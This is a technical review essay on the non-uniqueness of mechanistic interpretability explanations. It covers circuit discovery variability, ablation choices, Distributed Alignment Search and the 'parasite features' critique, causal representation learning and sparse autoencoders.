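Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits can look different while doing the same thing. They used a copying task in which a model given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" should continue with D. They kept this rule fixed but varied whether the words in the sequence were common or rare in the model's training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models using ACDC, which deletes connections one at a time if removing them barely affects the output.

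Rare and common words gave somewhat different circuits, but so did repeated runs with words of the same frequency. In the largest model, two circuits overlapped by an average of 38.5% when their words had the same frequency and 36.6% when the frequencies differed. Each circuit still worked about equally well on the word samples used to find the other circuits for the same frequency.

The researchers also looked at connections that appeared for at least three of their five sets of words. In every model except the smallest, these connections alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Interchange interventions gave similar results. In all but the smallest model, when the researchers copied a late layer's activations from a run with rare words into a run with common words, or the reverse, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time.

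These tests can detect different mechanisms, at least in networks built to have them, so they don't count any two circuits as equivalent. Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

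Makou and colleagues find direct support for two possible causes: unstable extraction, and several small subgraphs that work equally well. They leave open whether the models contain several independent pathways, because settling this would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disagrees that different circuits are interchangeable. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation of a model under the European Union's AI Act. The study varied seven settings of circuit discovery on GPT-2 and the name task, and every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and location in the model.

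Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. Much of this variation came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1%. That much disagreement between analysts would still be a problem for an auditor.

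To answer Makou and colleagues, Mahale checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. The circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, but circuits with their accuracy would agree almost that often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

This is a real difference from the copying experiments, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has many good and conflicting explanations. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections and got roughly half the examples right, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on about 92% of examples, close to the 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²) expected if their errors were unrelated. Their low kappa means that they made their few mistakes on different examples.

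The choice of search method may explain more of the disagreement. Mahale used methods that estimate the importance of each connection separately and keep the highest-ranked ones. Makou and colleagues tried one of these methods, and it often selected connections that didn't join up into a working circuit. In all but their smallest model, its circuits reached accuracies of 2% to 15%, while ACDC circuits of the same size reached 88% to 96%. No one has run both search methods and both sets of tests on the same task, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the search method.

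None of the seven settings in Mahale's study changed the variables. Every circuit was a set of connections from the same list, and the same program described them all, so the instability can't come from variable choice.

Makou and colleagues did change the level of description in one comparison. Many studies list the components in a circuit and, when testing it, keep every connection that leaves those components. When the researchers did this for the components in the connections common to all their word sets, accuracy was between 22 and 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the common connections. Two circuits with different connections may also contain the same components, so a researcher who lists only components would count them as one circuit. Listing components instead of connections is a mild change of variables, because the list of connections shows exactly what the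 list of components leaves out.

### What does it mean to remove a component?

Researchers test a circuit by removing everything outside it, or test a component by removing it, and the result can depend heavily on what they substitute for the removed part. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six ways in which such experiments often vary and shows that the scores of well-known circuits are highly sensitive to them.

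Yavuz describes an experiment in which a small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. These results leave open whether the selected neurons are part of how the model finds the capital of France.

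The activations typically had a size of about 2.5 but varied by only about 0.12 between questions. The model depends on these neurons staying near their usual values, so zeroing them does damage, but they don't seem to carry information about the particular question. As with zeroing neurons and setting them to their averages, the two ablations test different counterfactuals, and both results are correct.

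The same issue affects the comparison of rare and common words. Makou and colleagues found that connections specific to one word frequency helped more with words of that frequency, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This was the only sign that those connections did something specialised. The advantage appeared when they filled removed connections with activations from altered prompts, but not when they used zeros. However, zeros also left the three largest models close to failure on the task, so there may have been little advantage left to detect.

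In Mahale's data, the type of ablation and the altered prompts that went with it together accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size. Yet standardising the ablation alone left most of the disagreement between statements in place, reducing it only from 73.2% to 70.1%. Standardising the score used to judge circuits reduced it to 59.4%.

### Sorting the findings

| Finding | Most likely source | Verdict with the variables fixed |
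|---|---|---|
| 85 XOR circuits and 3,209 MNIST circuits (Méloux and colleagues) | Weak criteria and redundancy | Interventions could separate the two, but output scores alone don't |
| 45,543 XOR interpretations (Méloux and colleagues) | Weak criteria, harmless relabelling and variable choice | No verdict on the share of each |
| 159 XOR mappings (Méloux and colleagues) | Mostly variable choice | They survive interchange interventions, though wider ones might refute some and others may be duplicates |
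| And-Or and And-Or-And in the same network (Sutter and colleagues) | Variable choice | The tie appears when researchers allow non-linear maps |
| Any two of three connections are enough (Chen and colleagues) | Real redundancy | One rule covers every combination |
| Two GPT-2 circuits with 4.1% overlap (Chen and colleagues) | Weak criteria or redundancy | No verdict until someone tests whether the intact model uses both |
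| Disjoint sets of neurons that flip an answer (Yavuz) | Real redundancy | All subsets belong to one table of results |
| Zeroing and replacing neurons give different results (Yavuz) | Choice of ablation | Both results are correct |
| Different circuits for one copying task (Makou and colleagues) | Unstable extraction under weak criteria | No verdict on whether the models have independent pathways |
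| Components and connections give different pictures (Makou and colleagues) | Variable choice, in level of detail only | The finer list settles it |
| Conflicting statements about GPT-2 (Mahale) | Weak criteria and analysis settings, including ablation | No part comes from variable choice |

In most of the rows about pretrained models, little or none of the non-uniqueness comes from variable choice. This is partly because researchers treated attention heads, neurons and connections as given, so their experiments had little chance to show what happens under other variables. Better practice in circuit discovery, such as repeated runs, stricter scores and several kinds of ablation, should remove much of the multiplicity they found. It wouldn't break the tie between And-Or and And-Or-And, which comes from the maps the researchers allowed.

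Small networks offer the best chance of measuring how much variable choice contributes. Researchers could take the 159 mappings, overwrite the neurons with values that no input produces, and discard every mapping that fails. They could then merge mappings that differ only in where they place the same value along its path. The number left would be the number of rival choices of variables, at least for explanations built from whole neurons.

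## Does restricting how variables may be encoded give a unique answer?

Sutter and colleagues' theorem relies on maps that can rearrange a layer's activations almost arbitrarily, so an obvious response is to forbid such maps. Researchers could require variables to be sets of neurons, require them to be linear subspaces that a rotation can find, or require only that the map to them be simple. Each restriction rules out many contrived explanations, but none leaves exactly one explanation.

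### When does a network favour its own neurons?

The best reason to treat neurons as the variables is that most networks apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons and applies max(0, ·) to each neuron's weighted sum of inputs. The sums (1, −1) and (2, −2) become (1, 0) and (2, 0). If we rotate the sums clockwise by 45 degrees before applying the function, both become (0, 0), and no later weights can recover the difference. We can reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, without changing the network's output, but we can't do the same with a rotation.

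*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for networks with one hidden layer. It catalogues ways of changing a network's weights that leave its output the same on every input. These changes affect the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by undoing one of those steps, and none is a general rotation. The catalogue may be incomplete, but it supports the idea that neurons in such a layer are more than an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

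A purely linear stage, by contrast, allows any invertible linear change of encoding. If the next step computes y = Wh, we can replace h with Dh, where D is any invertible matrix, and W with WD⁻¹ without changing y. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) did this to the last step of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations, which measures the angle between them, changed by 0.13 on average.

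Transformers have both kinds of stage. Their layers communicate through a residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to through weight matrices. We can therefore rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to match, with some complications from normalisation. The blocks of neurons inside the layers have preferred coordinates because they apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately.

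Cain's procedure replaces a network with an equivalent one, whereas an alignment map leaves the weights alone and re-describes the activations. The algebra is similar, but an intervention could distinguish the old network from its replacement, because setting "the second unit" to 5 may have different effects in the two. No intervention can distinguish two descriptions of the same network, such as M and M*. So the freedom to rotate the residual stream is a reason to attach little importance to its individual coordinates, but it doesn't show which variables a particular network uses.

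The main weakness of restricting variables to whole neurons is that trained networks often spread a variable over many of them, as in the network that Geiger and colleagues trained on the two-pairs task. The whole-neuron alignment closest to their perfect rotation had an IIA of only 73%, and a search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 60%. The restriction also does not guarantee a unique answer when whole-neuron mappings do exist, since the 159 mappings for the XOR network all used whole neurons.

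### Distributed Alignment Search

Geiger and colleagues found their rotation for the two-pairs network with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which is now the standard method for finding linear variables. It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables will get.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and apply the same rotation to both sets of activations.
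3. Copy the coordinates assigned to a variable from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the matching intervention, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch.

The search repeats steps 2 to 4 over many pairs of inputs. Only the rotation changes, and the network's weights stay fixed.

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode variables as directions in a layer's activation space. The argument for linear variables is that each later unit takes a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so a single unit can detect a direction in one step. Many experiments have also found features along directions that don't line up with neurons.

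DAS can reject algorithms. On the two-pairs network, the algorithm that stores only the first object scored about 50%, as it did in Sutter and colleagues' tests. But a high score can still leave it unclear what a variable represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an early language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. They found a set of directions with 100% IIA for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second.

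A second rotation split those directions into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. BERT may therefore store the two words at that layer and compare them later, rather than having already worked out the relation between them. When the researchers tried to split B₁ in the two-pairs network in the same way, they got about 51%, which suggests that this network had discarded the objects and kept the relation. A further test resolved the ambiguity in both cases, so it was underdetermination by evidence.

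The linear restriction also rules out less when the layer is larger. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the two-pairs task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large enough layer contains many accidental directions that a rotation can use.

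### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that methods like DAS can create a variable instead of finding one. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃

The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. The signal appears to travel through h₃.

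Even so, we can control the output without changing h₃. Take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, and patch along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. This copies the sum h₁ + h₂, which is 5 in the source run, and keeps the difference h₁ − h₂ at its base value of 1. The patched values are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h₃.

Makelov and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GPT-2 on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names, first among the neurons of layer 8 and then in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how far each patch shifted the model towards the wrong name, where 0% means no shift and 100% means the model on average no longer prefers either name. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later weights map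 to zero and patched again.

| Site | Shift from the DAS direction | Shift without the ignored part | Shift from patching the whole site | Answers changed by the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 neurons | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% | 4.2% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% | 74.8% |

The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect, but the direction among the neurons loses most of it. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction among the neurons was an illusion, because its effect depended on activity that normally doesn't affect the model's output.

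Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected both the evidence and the label "illusion". GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the answers right, so they read a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half is large for a single component, since three such components together could change the answer. Both readings seem reasonable, but a result this weak can't show that DAS is misleading when its IIA is high.

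Wu and colleagues also argued that the test would reject h₃. In their calculation, removing the ignored part of h₃'s direction lowers the output in our example from 5 to 1.8, because the trimmed direction is left shorter than one unit. Patching along the line it spans requires restoring its length, which brings the output back to 5. The same is true of the diagonal direction, so in this tiny network the test accepts both and can't distinguish the supposed illusion from h₃.

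Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, because a rotation gives the diagonal direction the role of h₃. They add that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix a block's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components. Wu and colleagues consider the diagonal direction a genuine discovery about a distributed representation. In rotated coordinates the network computes x − x + x, and it can be described as copying its input in two different ways.

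They suggest that aligning more of the hidden units could distinguish the two versions, since intervening on the second unit has different effects in each. That would work for two separate networks, but not for two descriptions of one network, because "intervening on the second unit" then means a different edit in each description.

### How can gender appear to control a verb?

*Parasite Features* describes a broader version of the problem. Suppose a language model correctly follows singular subjects with "is" and plural ones with "are", and a copy of it has one extra neuron, which is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it does not affect the copy's output. An alignment map can still make gender appear to control the verb.

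To see how, let g be the extra neuron's activation and n the activation along a direction that controls the verb, with "are" whenever n is above 0. Suppose n is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman", since both are singular. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

d = (g + n)/√2, e = (n − g)/√2

| Run | g | n | d | e | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.06 | 0.35 | is |
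| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.35 | −1.06 | is |
| "The man", with d copied from "the woman" and e held | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | are |
| "The man", with g copied from "the woman" and n held | 1 | −0.5 | 0.35 | −1.06 | is |

Copying d from the feminine sentence changes the verb to "are", as if the model followed a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

The general recipe needs two directions in a layer. Activations along a discriminative direction are above some positive threshold for inputs with a given feature and below the matching negative threshold for inputs without it. A steering direction controls a behaviour, which the model shows when the activation along that direction is high enough and doesn't show when it is low enough. A parasite feature is a variable that an alignment map creates by using a discriminative direction to push activations along a steering direction, even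 though the two directions are causally independent in the model.

*Parasite Features* proves that a reversible linear map can do this whenever the two groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. Patching one coordinate of a linear map changes the base activations to

h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

where r is the direction the patch reads from and w is the direction it writes to. A linear map can read gender and write a large change in verb number. In a rotation, r and w are the same, so the patch can't amplify what it reads. In the table, a difference of 2 in g moves n by only 1, the most that any rotation of g and n can achieve. If n had started at −3, a rotation would have failed, but a linear map could have made the change three or four times larger. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

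The experiments used a map that rotates the whole layer and then applies a linear map to two of the coordinates, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The researchers trained this map to make subject gender control verb number in Pythia-1B, and it had strong effects on held-out sentences. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best patches made the verb form predicted by this nonsensical rule about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for rotations alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both reached about 12 times. Rotations alone may therefore be finding parasites too, though the researchers leave this open.

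Unlike the idea that gender controls verb number, the hypothesis in the second experiment was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, carry the one, and get 91. The hypothesis, taken from a benchmark for interpretability methods, was that language models also store whether to carry. If so, patching in this variable's value from "18 and 11", where nothing carries, should change the answer for 27 and 64 to 81.

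Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of such problems correctly, yet rotations had failed to find the carry variable in it. The slightly more flexible map appeared to succeed. But the researchers then looked for maps of the same kind that made the carry change the answer by other amounts, and for every number from 1 to 9 they found one that worked at least 96.6% of the time. With the map for 3, for example, the patch above should give 88. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 3, so the success of the map for 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry there.

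These results make Makelov and colleagues' illusions a special case, in which later weights ignore the discriminative direction and the steering direction is dormant. Neither condition is necessary. The model may use the discriminative direction for something else, as it uses gender to choose between "he" and "she", and the steering direction may already be active. Removing the ignored part of a direction could therefore miss a parasite, and Wu and colleagues' defence of using ignored directions doesn't cover such a case.

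*Parasite Features* argues that the problem is likely to be pervasive, since models often contain both kinds of direction. In a further test on Llama, a map made a review's topic (food or entertainment) appear to control its sentiment (positive or negative). On sentences with new vocabulary, the patches made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other. The researchers chose these tasks to exhibit parasites, though, so the results don't measure how often variables found in good-faith studies of a model are parasitic. Finding a parasite also doesn't show that the real variable is absent, since Llama could store the carry in a non-linear form.

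### Could more interventions expose a parasite?

The rule about gender fails even without an intervention, because it predicts "are" after "the woman" and the model outputs "is". The rule would also fail on a patch from one feminine sentence into another, but the researchers trained the map to leave the verb unchanged in such cases. As with the untrained Pythia models, an algorithm can score high on selected patches even though the network doesn't follow it.

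The carry variable is harder to dismiss, because Llama does add correctly. But if the map's first coordinate held the carry, erasing it would leave the model with the same carry value for every problem, and its answer should be wrong by ten whenever a problem needs the other value. Removing both of the map's special coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The researchers treat this as strong evidence that the coordinate does not hold the carry, but not as proof, because later components may have compensated.

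They also moved prompts to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates. The prompts with and without a carry formed two groups, separated along one diagonal, but both groups were in a region where the answer didn't change. Only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. They repeated the test on ordinary subject-verb agreement, where whether the subject is singular or plural does control the verb. In that test, each group was already in the region that produced its own verb form.

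These interventions can refute the claim that the model relies on this coordinate for its carry. To that extent, the evidence so far doesn't determine whether the coordinate is a real carry variable or a parasite, but better tests can. It would also help to patch the carry together with the benchmark algorithm's other two variables, the sum of the ones digits and the sum of the tens digits, because a map that imitates one variable might not fit all three.

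However, more interventions can't refute a complete description in the parasite's coordinates. In every row of the table above, and after any other edit to g and n, the verb is "are" exactly when d + e is above 0. Copying g changes d and e by equal and opposite amounts, so the changes cancel. Someone who prefers d and e can say that gender affects the verb along two routes that cancel in ordinary sentences. This is underdetermination by variable choice, as with M and M*.

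We still have a reason to prefer g and n. Researchers in causal inference usually assume that effects don't cancel exactly, and the description in terms of g and n needs no cancellation. Makelov and colleagues argue similarly about GPT-2. On their evidence, nearly every block of neurons between two components that pass a feature from one to the other would have to contain a pair of cancelling routes, which they find implausible. This preference seems a sensible default, though it would mislead us if training had produced two routes that cancel.

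### How simple should the map be?

The remaining proposal is to allow any kind of map but to prefer simple ones, on the grounds that a simple map can't do much of the algorithm's computation itself. But it is hard to decide how much complexity to allow. Rotations missed the carry in Llama, and a slightly more flexible map found a parasite. The simplest maps will miss variables that networks encode in more complicated ways, and there is growing evidence that such variables exist, but allowing more complex maps raises accuracy for real and spurious variables alike.

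Reporting accuracy at several levels of map complexity, instead of choosing one, would help. In the network trained on And-Or-And, for example, And-Or matches And-Or-And's accuracy only when the map is non-linear, which is a good reason to prefer And-Or-And. But when one algorithm scores 90% with a rotation and another scores 99% with a non-linear map, these scores don't determine whether the extra nine points justify the more complex map.

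Testing on new examples is necessary, but it doesn't settle how strictly to restrict encodings either. A direction among the 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 block has 3,071 adjustable numbers, and Wu and colleagues fitted theirs with only 200 pairs of sentences, so a search could easily overfit its training data. Wu and colleagues criticise Makelov and colleagues for fitting and testing some directions on a single pair of facts. New examples would expose such overfitting, but the parasite features passed on new examples because they use directions that exist throughout the data. A penalty for complexity would not separate parasites from genuine linear variables, because with a rotation each takes one direction to specify.

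We could base the rule on the architecture and allow only those changes of variables that adjusting the network's weights could absorb. This rule is principled, but it is too strict for a block of neurons and too lenient for a purely linear stage. For the neurons, it would permit little more than reordering and scaling, which would exclude many of the distributed variables that DAS finds. For the linear stage, it would permit every reversible linear map, and *Parasite Features* proves its main theorem for those maps.

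Theiss and colleagues propose removing the freedom differently, by choosing the equivalent network with the smallest sum of squared weights. Under certain conditions, all networks that achieve this minimum have the same pattern of similarities between their activations for different inputs, however many neurons they have. Each feature then affects these similarities in proportion to its contribution to the output. Gradient descent found six different two-neuron networks that solve XOR, and for each one the rule gives a single pattern that holds at every width.

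This rule would remove the inert gender neuron, whose incoming weights add to the total without affecting the output. But the result applies only to networks with one hidden layer. A rotation also leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged, so we can't determine which coordinates to use from that pattern alone. The rule also replaces the network we wanted to explain with one that has a smaller total. And it wouldn't remove gender from a real language model, which needs it to choose between "he" and "she", so a map could still connect gender to the verb.

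## Can the variables be recovered from data instead of chosen?

Even when the alignment map is limited, a researcher still has to propose the variables. Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover them from data instead. They assume that a few hidden causal variables produced what we observe, as the positions of balls determine the pixels in a photograph of them. They then study when a learning method can recover those variables. Joshi and colleagues describe the aim as finding assumptions that make the hidden variables identifiable up to simple differences, such as their order and scale. In a neural network, the observations would be a layer's activations, and the hidden variables would be the concepts the layer encodes.

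### Why isn't reconstruction enough?

The simplest approach is to train two networks together as an autoencoder. The encoder turns each observation into a code, and the decoder turns the code back into the observation. Suppose the code is the true hidden variables z, and the decoder g reproduces every observation perfectly. For any one-to-one change of variables m, a second autoencoder could use the code u = m(z) and the decoder g(m⁻¹(u)). It would reproduce the same observations, so low reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer z to u.

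Requiring the variables in the code to be independent doesn't solve the problem. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and follow the same bell curve centred on 0, and treat each pair of values as a point on a plane. Suppose we rotate every point about the origin by 90 degrees times its distance from the origin. The point (1, 0) moves to (0, 1), and (2, 0) moves to (−2, 0). The cloud of points looks the same from every direction, so this rotation leaves its distribution unchanged, and the new coordinates are also independent. But each new coordinate depends on both z₁ and z₂. The same construction works for other independent continuous variables, because we can first convert each one to a bell curve.

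Joshi and colleagues cite general results proved by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) to show that nobody can recover hidden variables from unlabelled data without assuming additional structure.

### What do interventions on hidden variables add?

Interventions can supply that structure, as a simple theorem shows. Suppose that:

- each observed number is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, and the observed numbers together determine the hidden variables;
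- for each hidden variable, we have a dataset in which a hard intervention holds that variable constant;
- in each of these datasets, no weighted sum of the other hidden variables is constant (unless all its weights are zero).

The data then identify the hidden variables up to order and scale. To see why, take a weighted sum of the observed numbers that varies in ordinary data but is constant when the intervention holds z_j fixed. It is also a weighted sum of the hidden variables, c₁z₁ + … + cₙzₙ. Under the intervention, z_j is constant, so the rest of the sum must be constant too. By the third assumption, every other weight is then zero, and the sum is c_j z_j. The hidden variables may affect one another, as long as each has its own independent noise.

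In the earlier example of two particles, suppose we can see only C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. If something holds P₁ at 2 while P₂ moves from 3 to 4 to 5, C goes from 7 to 8 to 9 and D goes from 8 to 10 to 12. The only linear combination of C and D that stays constant, apart from its multiples, is 2C − D, which equals 3P₁. In a second dataset, where P₂ is held fixed and P₁ varies, the constant combination is 2D − C, which equals 3P₂.

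Researchers have proved many theorems with weaker assumptions. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) brings 30 of them under one framework, including several that need one or two interventions per hidden variable.

But if the interventions had held C fixed in one dataset and D in the other, the same calculation would have recovered C and D. We can't use the theorem to determine which pair contains the true variables, because it assumes that the interventions already target them. A biologist who can switch off a single gene may have good grounds for this assumption. A researcher who edits a network's activations can hold P₁ fixed as easily as C, so they have to choose which variables count as single targets, and the theorem then recovers the variables they chose.

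The "interventions" in these theorems need not be real. In simulations, Yao and colleagues found that methods designed for interventional data need only some property of a group of hidden variables, such as its distribution, to stay the same across datasets. Researchers can therefore recover the variables without causal assumptions, but they often need such assumptions to work out which variables cause which.

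### Can natural variation supply the targets?

The best hope for applying this approach to neural networks is that the data may contain suitable changes that the researcher didn't design. Two product reviews might differ only in sentiment, and two others only in topic. Sparse shift autoencoders, which Shruti Joshi and three co-authors introduced in 2025, use such pairs. They are trained to find a code in which the difference between two activations involves only a few variables. Nobody has to label what changed or say how many concepts there are. Joshi and colleagues report that, under its assumptions, the method identifies, up to order and scale, the concepts that vary in the data.

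Sparse changes can favour one set of variables. Suppose sentiment adds a multiple of (2, 1) to a layer's activations and topic adds a multiple of (1, 2). If two inputs differ only in sentiment or only in topic, we can describe the difference in their activations with one number by using these two directions. With any other two directions, at least one of these kinds of difference takes two numbers to describe. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't recover them separately.

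The same principle could even choose between M and M*, the two algorithms for the two-pairs task that no intervention could separate. For inputs of 0 and 1, changing one object in a pair always changes whether that pair matches:

| Difference between two inputs | What changes in M | What changes in M* |
|---|---|---|
| One object in the second pair | B₂ | D₂ |
| One object in the first pair | B₁ | D₁ and D₂ |
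| One object in each pair | B₁ and B₂ | D₁ |

M gives the sparser description if the data contain the first two kinds of difference, and M* does if they contain the first and third. Natural variation can therefore favor one description over the other when interventions on the network cannot, but which one it favors depends on the data. The researcher no longer chooses the variables directly, but still chooses the data and how to pair the examples.

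Variation in the inputs also shows only which concepts the activations distinguish. Sentences that differ only in gender or only in number would favour separate variables for gender and number over the rotated pair that made gender appear to control the verb. We would still have to intervene to find out what the model does with either variable.

### Learning an algorithm from the wiring

The network's own connections are another source of structure. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, study systems in which many low-level variables affect one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors. They prove that a model of the factors is a causal abstraction of the whole system, so nobody has to propose the high-level algorithm in advance.

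The wiring identifies the factors, up to order, if each factor has a low-level variable that feeds into it and no other factor, and another that depends on it and no other factor.

The hand-built network for the two-pairs task meets this condition. Units u₁ and u₂ feed only into *p*, the first pair's difference, and u₃ and u₄ feed only into *q*, the second pair's. The second hidden layer has one unit that depends on *p* alone and one that depends on *q* alone. The wiring therefore identifies *p* and *q* as the factors and excludes the rival grouping of u₁ with u₃ and u₂ with u₄, which had passed every interchange intervention.

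A small change to the wiring alters this result. If we delete the units that hold *p* and *q*, all 16 ordinary answers stay correct, as we saw, but the wiring now gives one factor instead of two. This is because the two remaining units in the second hidden layer both depend on all four units in the first, and only through *p* − *q*.

Anchors also don't determine the factors' values, since we can relabel any factor's values one-to-one and adjust the rules that use that factor. Saulus and colleagues show that if each factor is a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it, only its scale and zero point remain undetermined.

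A bigger limitation is that anchors are defined relative to the low-level variables, here the neurons. If we rotated the layer first, most coordinates would feed into several factors, and the anchors would usually disappear. The method therefore depends on the reasons for preferring neurons to rotated coordinates. Researchers also have to choose the number of factors and a limit on how dense the wiring can be. That limit probably matters a lot in ordinary trained networks, where almost every neuron has some connection to every neuron in the next layer.

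In simulations with known factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones across 13 settings. In one setting with 64 variables and six factors, the correlation was 0.93, and randomly rotating the learned factors lowered it to 0.64, so the method had evidently recovered the individual factors, not just the space they span.

The researchers also trained five small networks to recognise numbers divisible by 6, expecting them to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. The learned factors scored an average of 0.72 for the expected concepts on a measure of dependence from 0 to 1, and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, but the dependence score for divisibility by 3 was only 0.32. The networks may use some other method, or the search may have missed the variable. Saulus and colleagues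 say the results are hard to interpret.

### Is it enough to recover groups of variables?

Sometimes the data identify a group of hidden variables without identifying its members. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe this as weaker but often more realistic than recovering each variable separately. In block identifiability, as researchers call it, each learned block of coordinates is a one-to-one function of one true block:

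learned block *k* = Ψ_k(true block π(*k*))

Here π reorders the blocks, and Ψ_k may mix the variables inside a block but brings in nothing from outside it.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows that this ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Suppose that each high-level concept depends on one block, and that researchers intervene only on whole blocks. Then any one-to-one change within the blocks, followed by any reordering of the coordinates, preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks, provided we keep track of where each block went. No larger class of changes is guaranteed to preserve them all.

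A change of variables that mixes blocks can turn a hard intervention into an edit that depends on the state of the system, as happened when we translated "set B₁ to 0" from M into M*. But some mixing changes happen to preserve a particular abstraction. In an example from Zaghw and colleagues, every variable is 0 or 1, the first block contains X₁ and X₂, and its concept is X₁ xor X₂. Replacing X₁ with X₁ xor X₃ and X₂ with X₂ xor X₃ brings in X₃ from the other block, but X₃ appears twice in the concept and cancels out. The same replacement would not preserve an abstraction that used X₁ alone.

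Zaghw and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated data by training a reference autoencoder and ten others, then keeping the four others that reconstructed the data accurately. Edits to whole blocks in the reference model carried over to all four, with errors of at most 1.2% of the data's variance. This is useful to researchers who already know the blocks. But the theorem takes the boundaries between blocks as given, so it can't be used to choose between M and M*, which differ in where those boundaries lie.

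### Sparse autoencoders and dictionary size

Most researchers who want variables without choosing them by hand train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations. The autoencoder usually has many more variables, called features, than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active on any one input. In the common TopK version, the encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder gives each feature a direction in the layer's activation space. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to say what it represents.

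Sparsity is the additional structure here. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether a large enough autoencoder would find the true features by varying the dictionary size, or number of features, from 768 to 98,304 in GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. The larger dictionary had found information that the smaller one missed.

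Larger dictionaries combine features as well as adding new ones, so we can't just increase the size until nothing new appears. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square" together. A dictionary of nine can give each combination its own feature, so it needs only one to describe a blue square. The second description is sparser, so training favours it when the dictionary is large enough, although most people would probably consider colour and shape the more basic variables.

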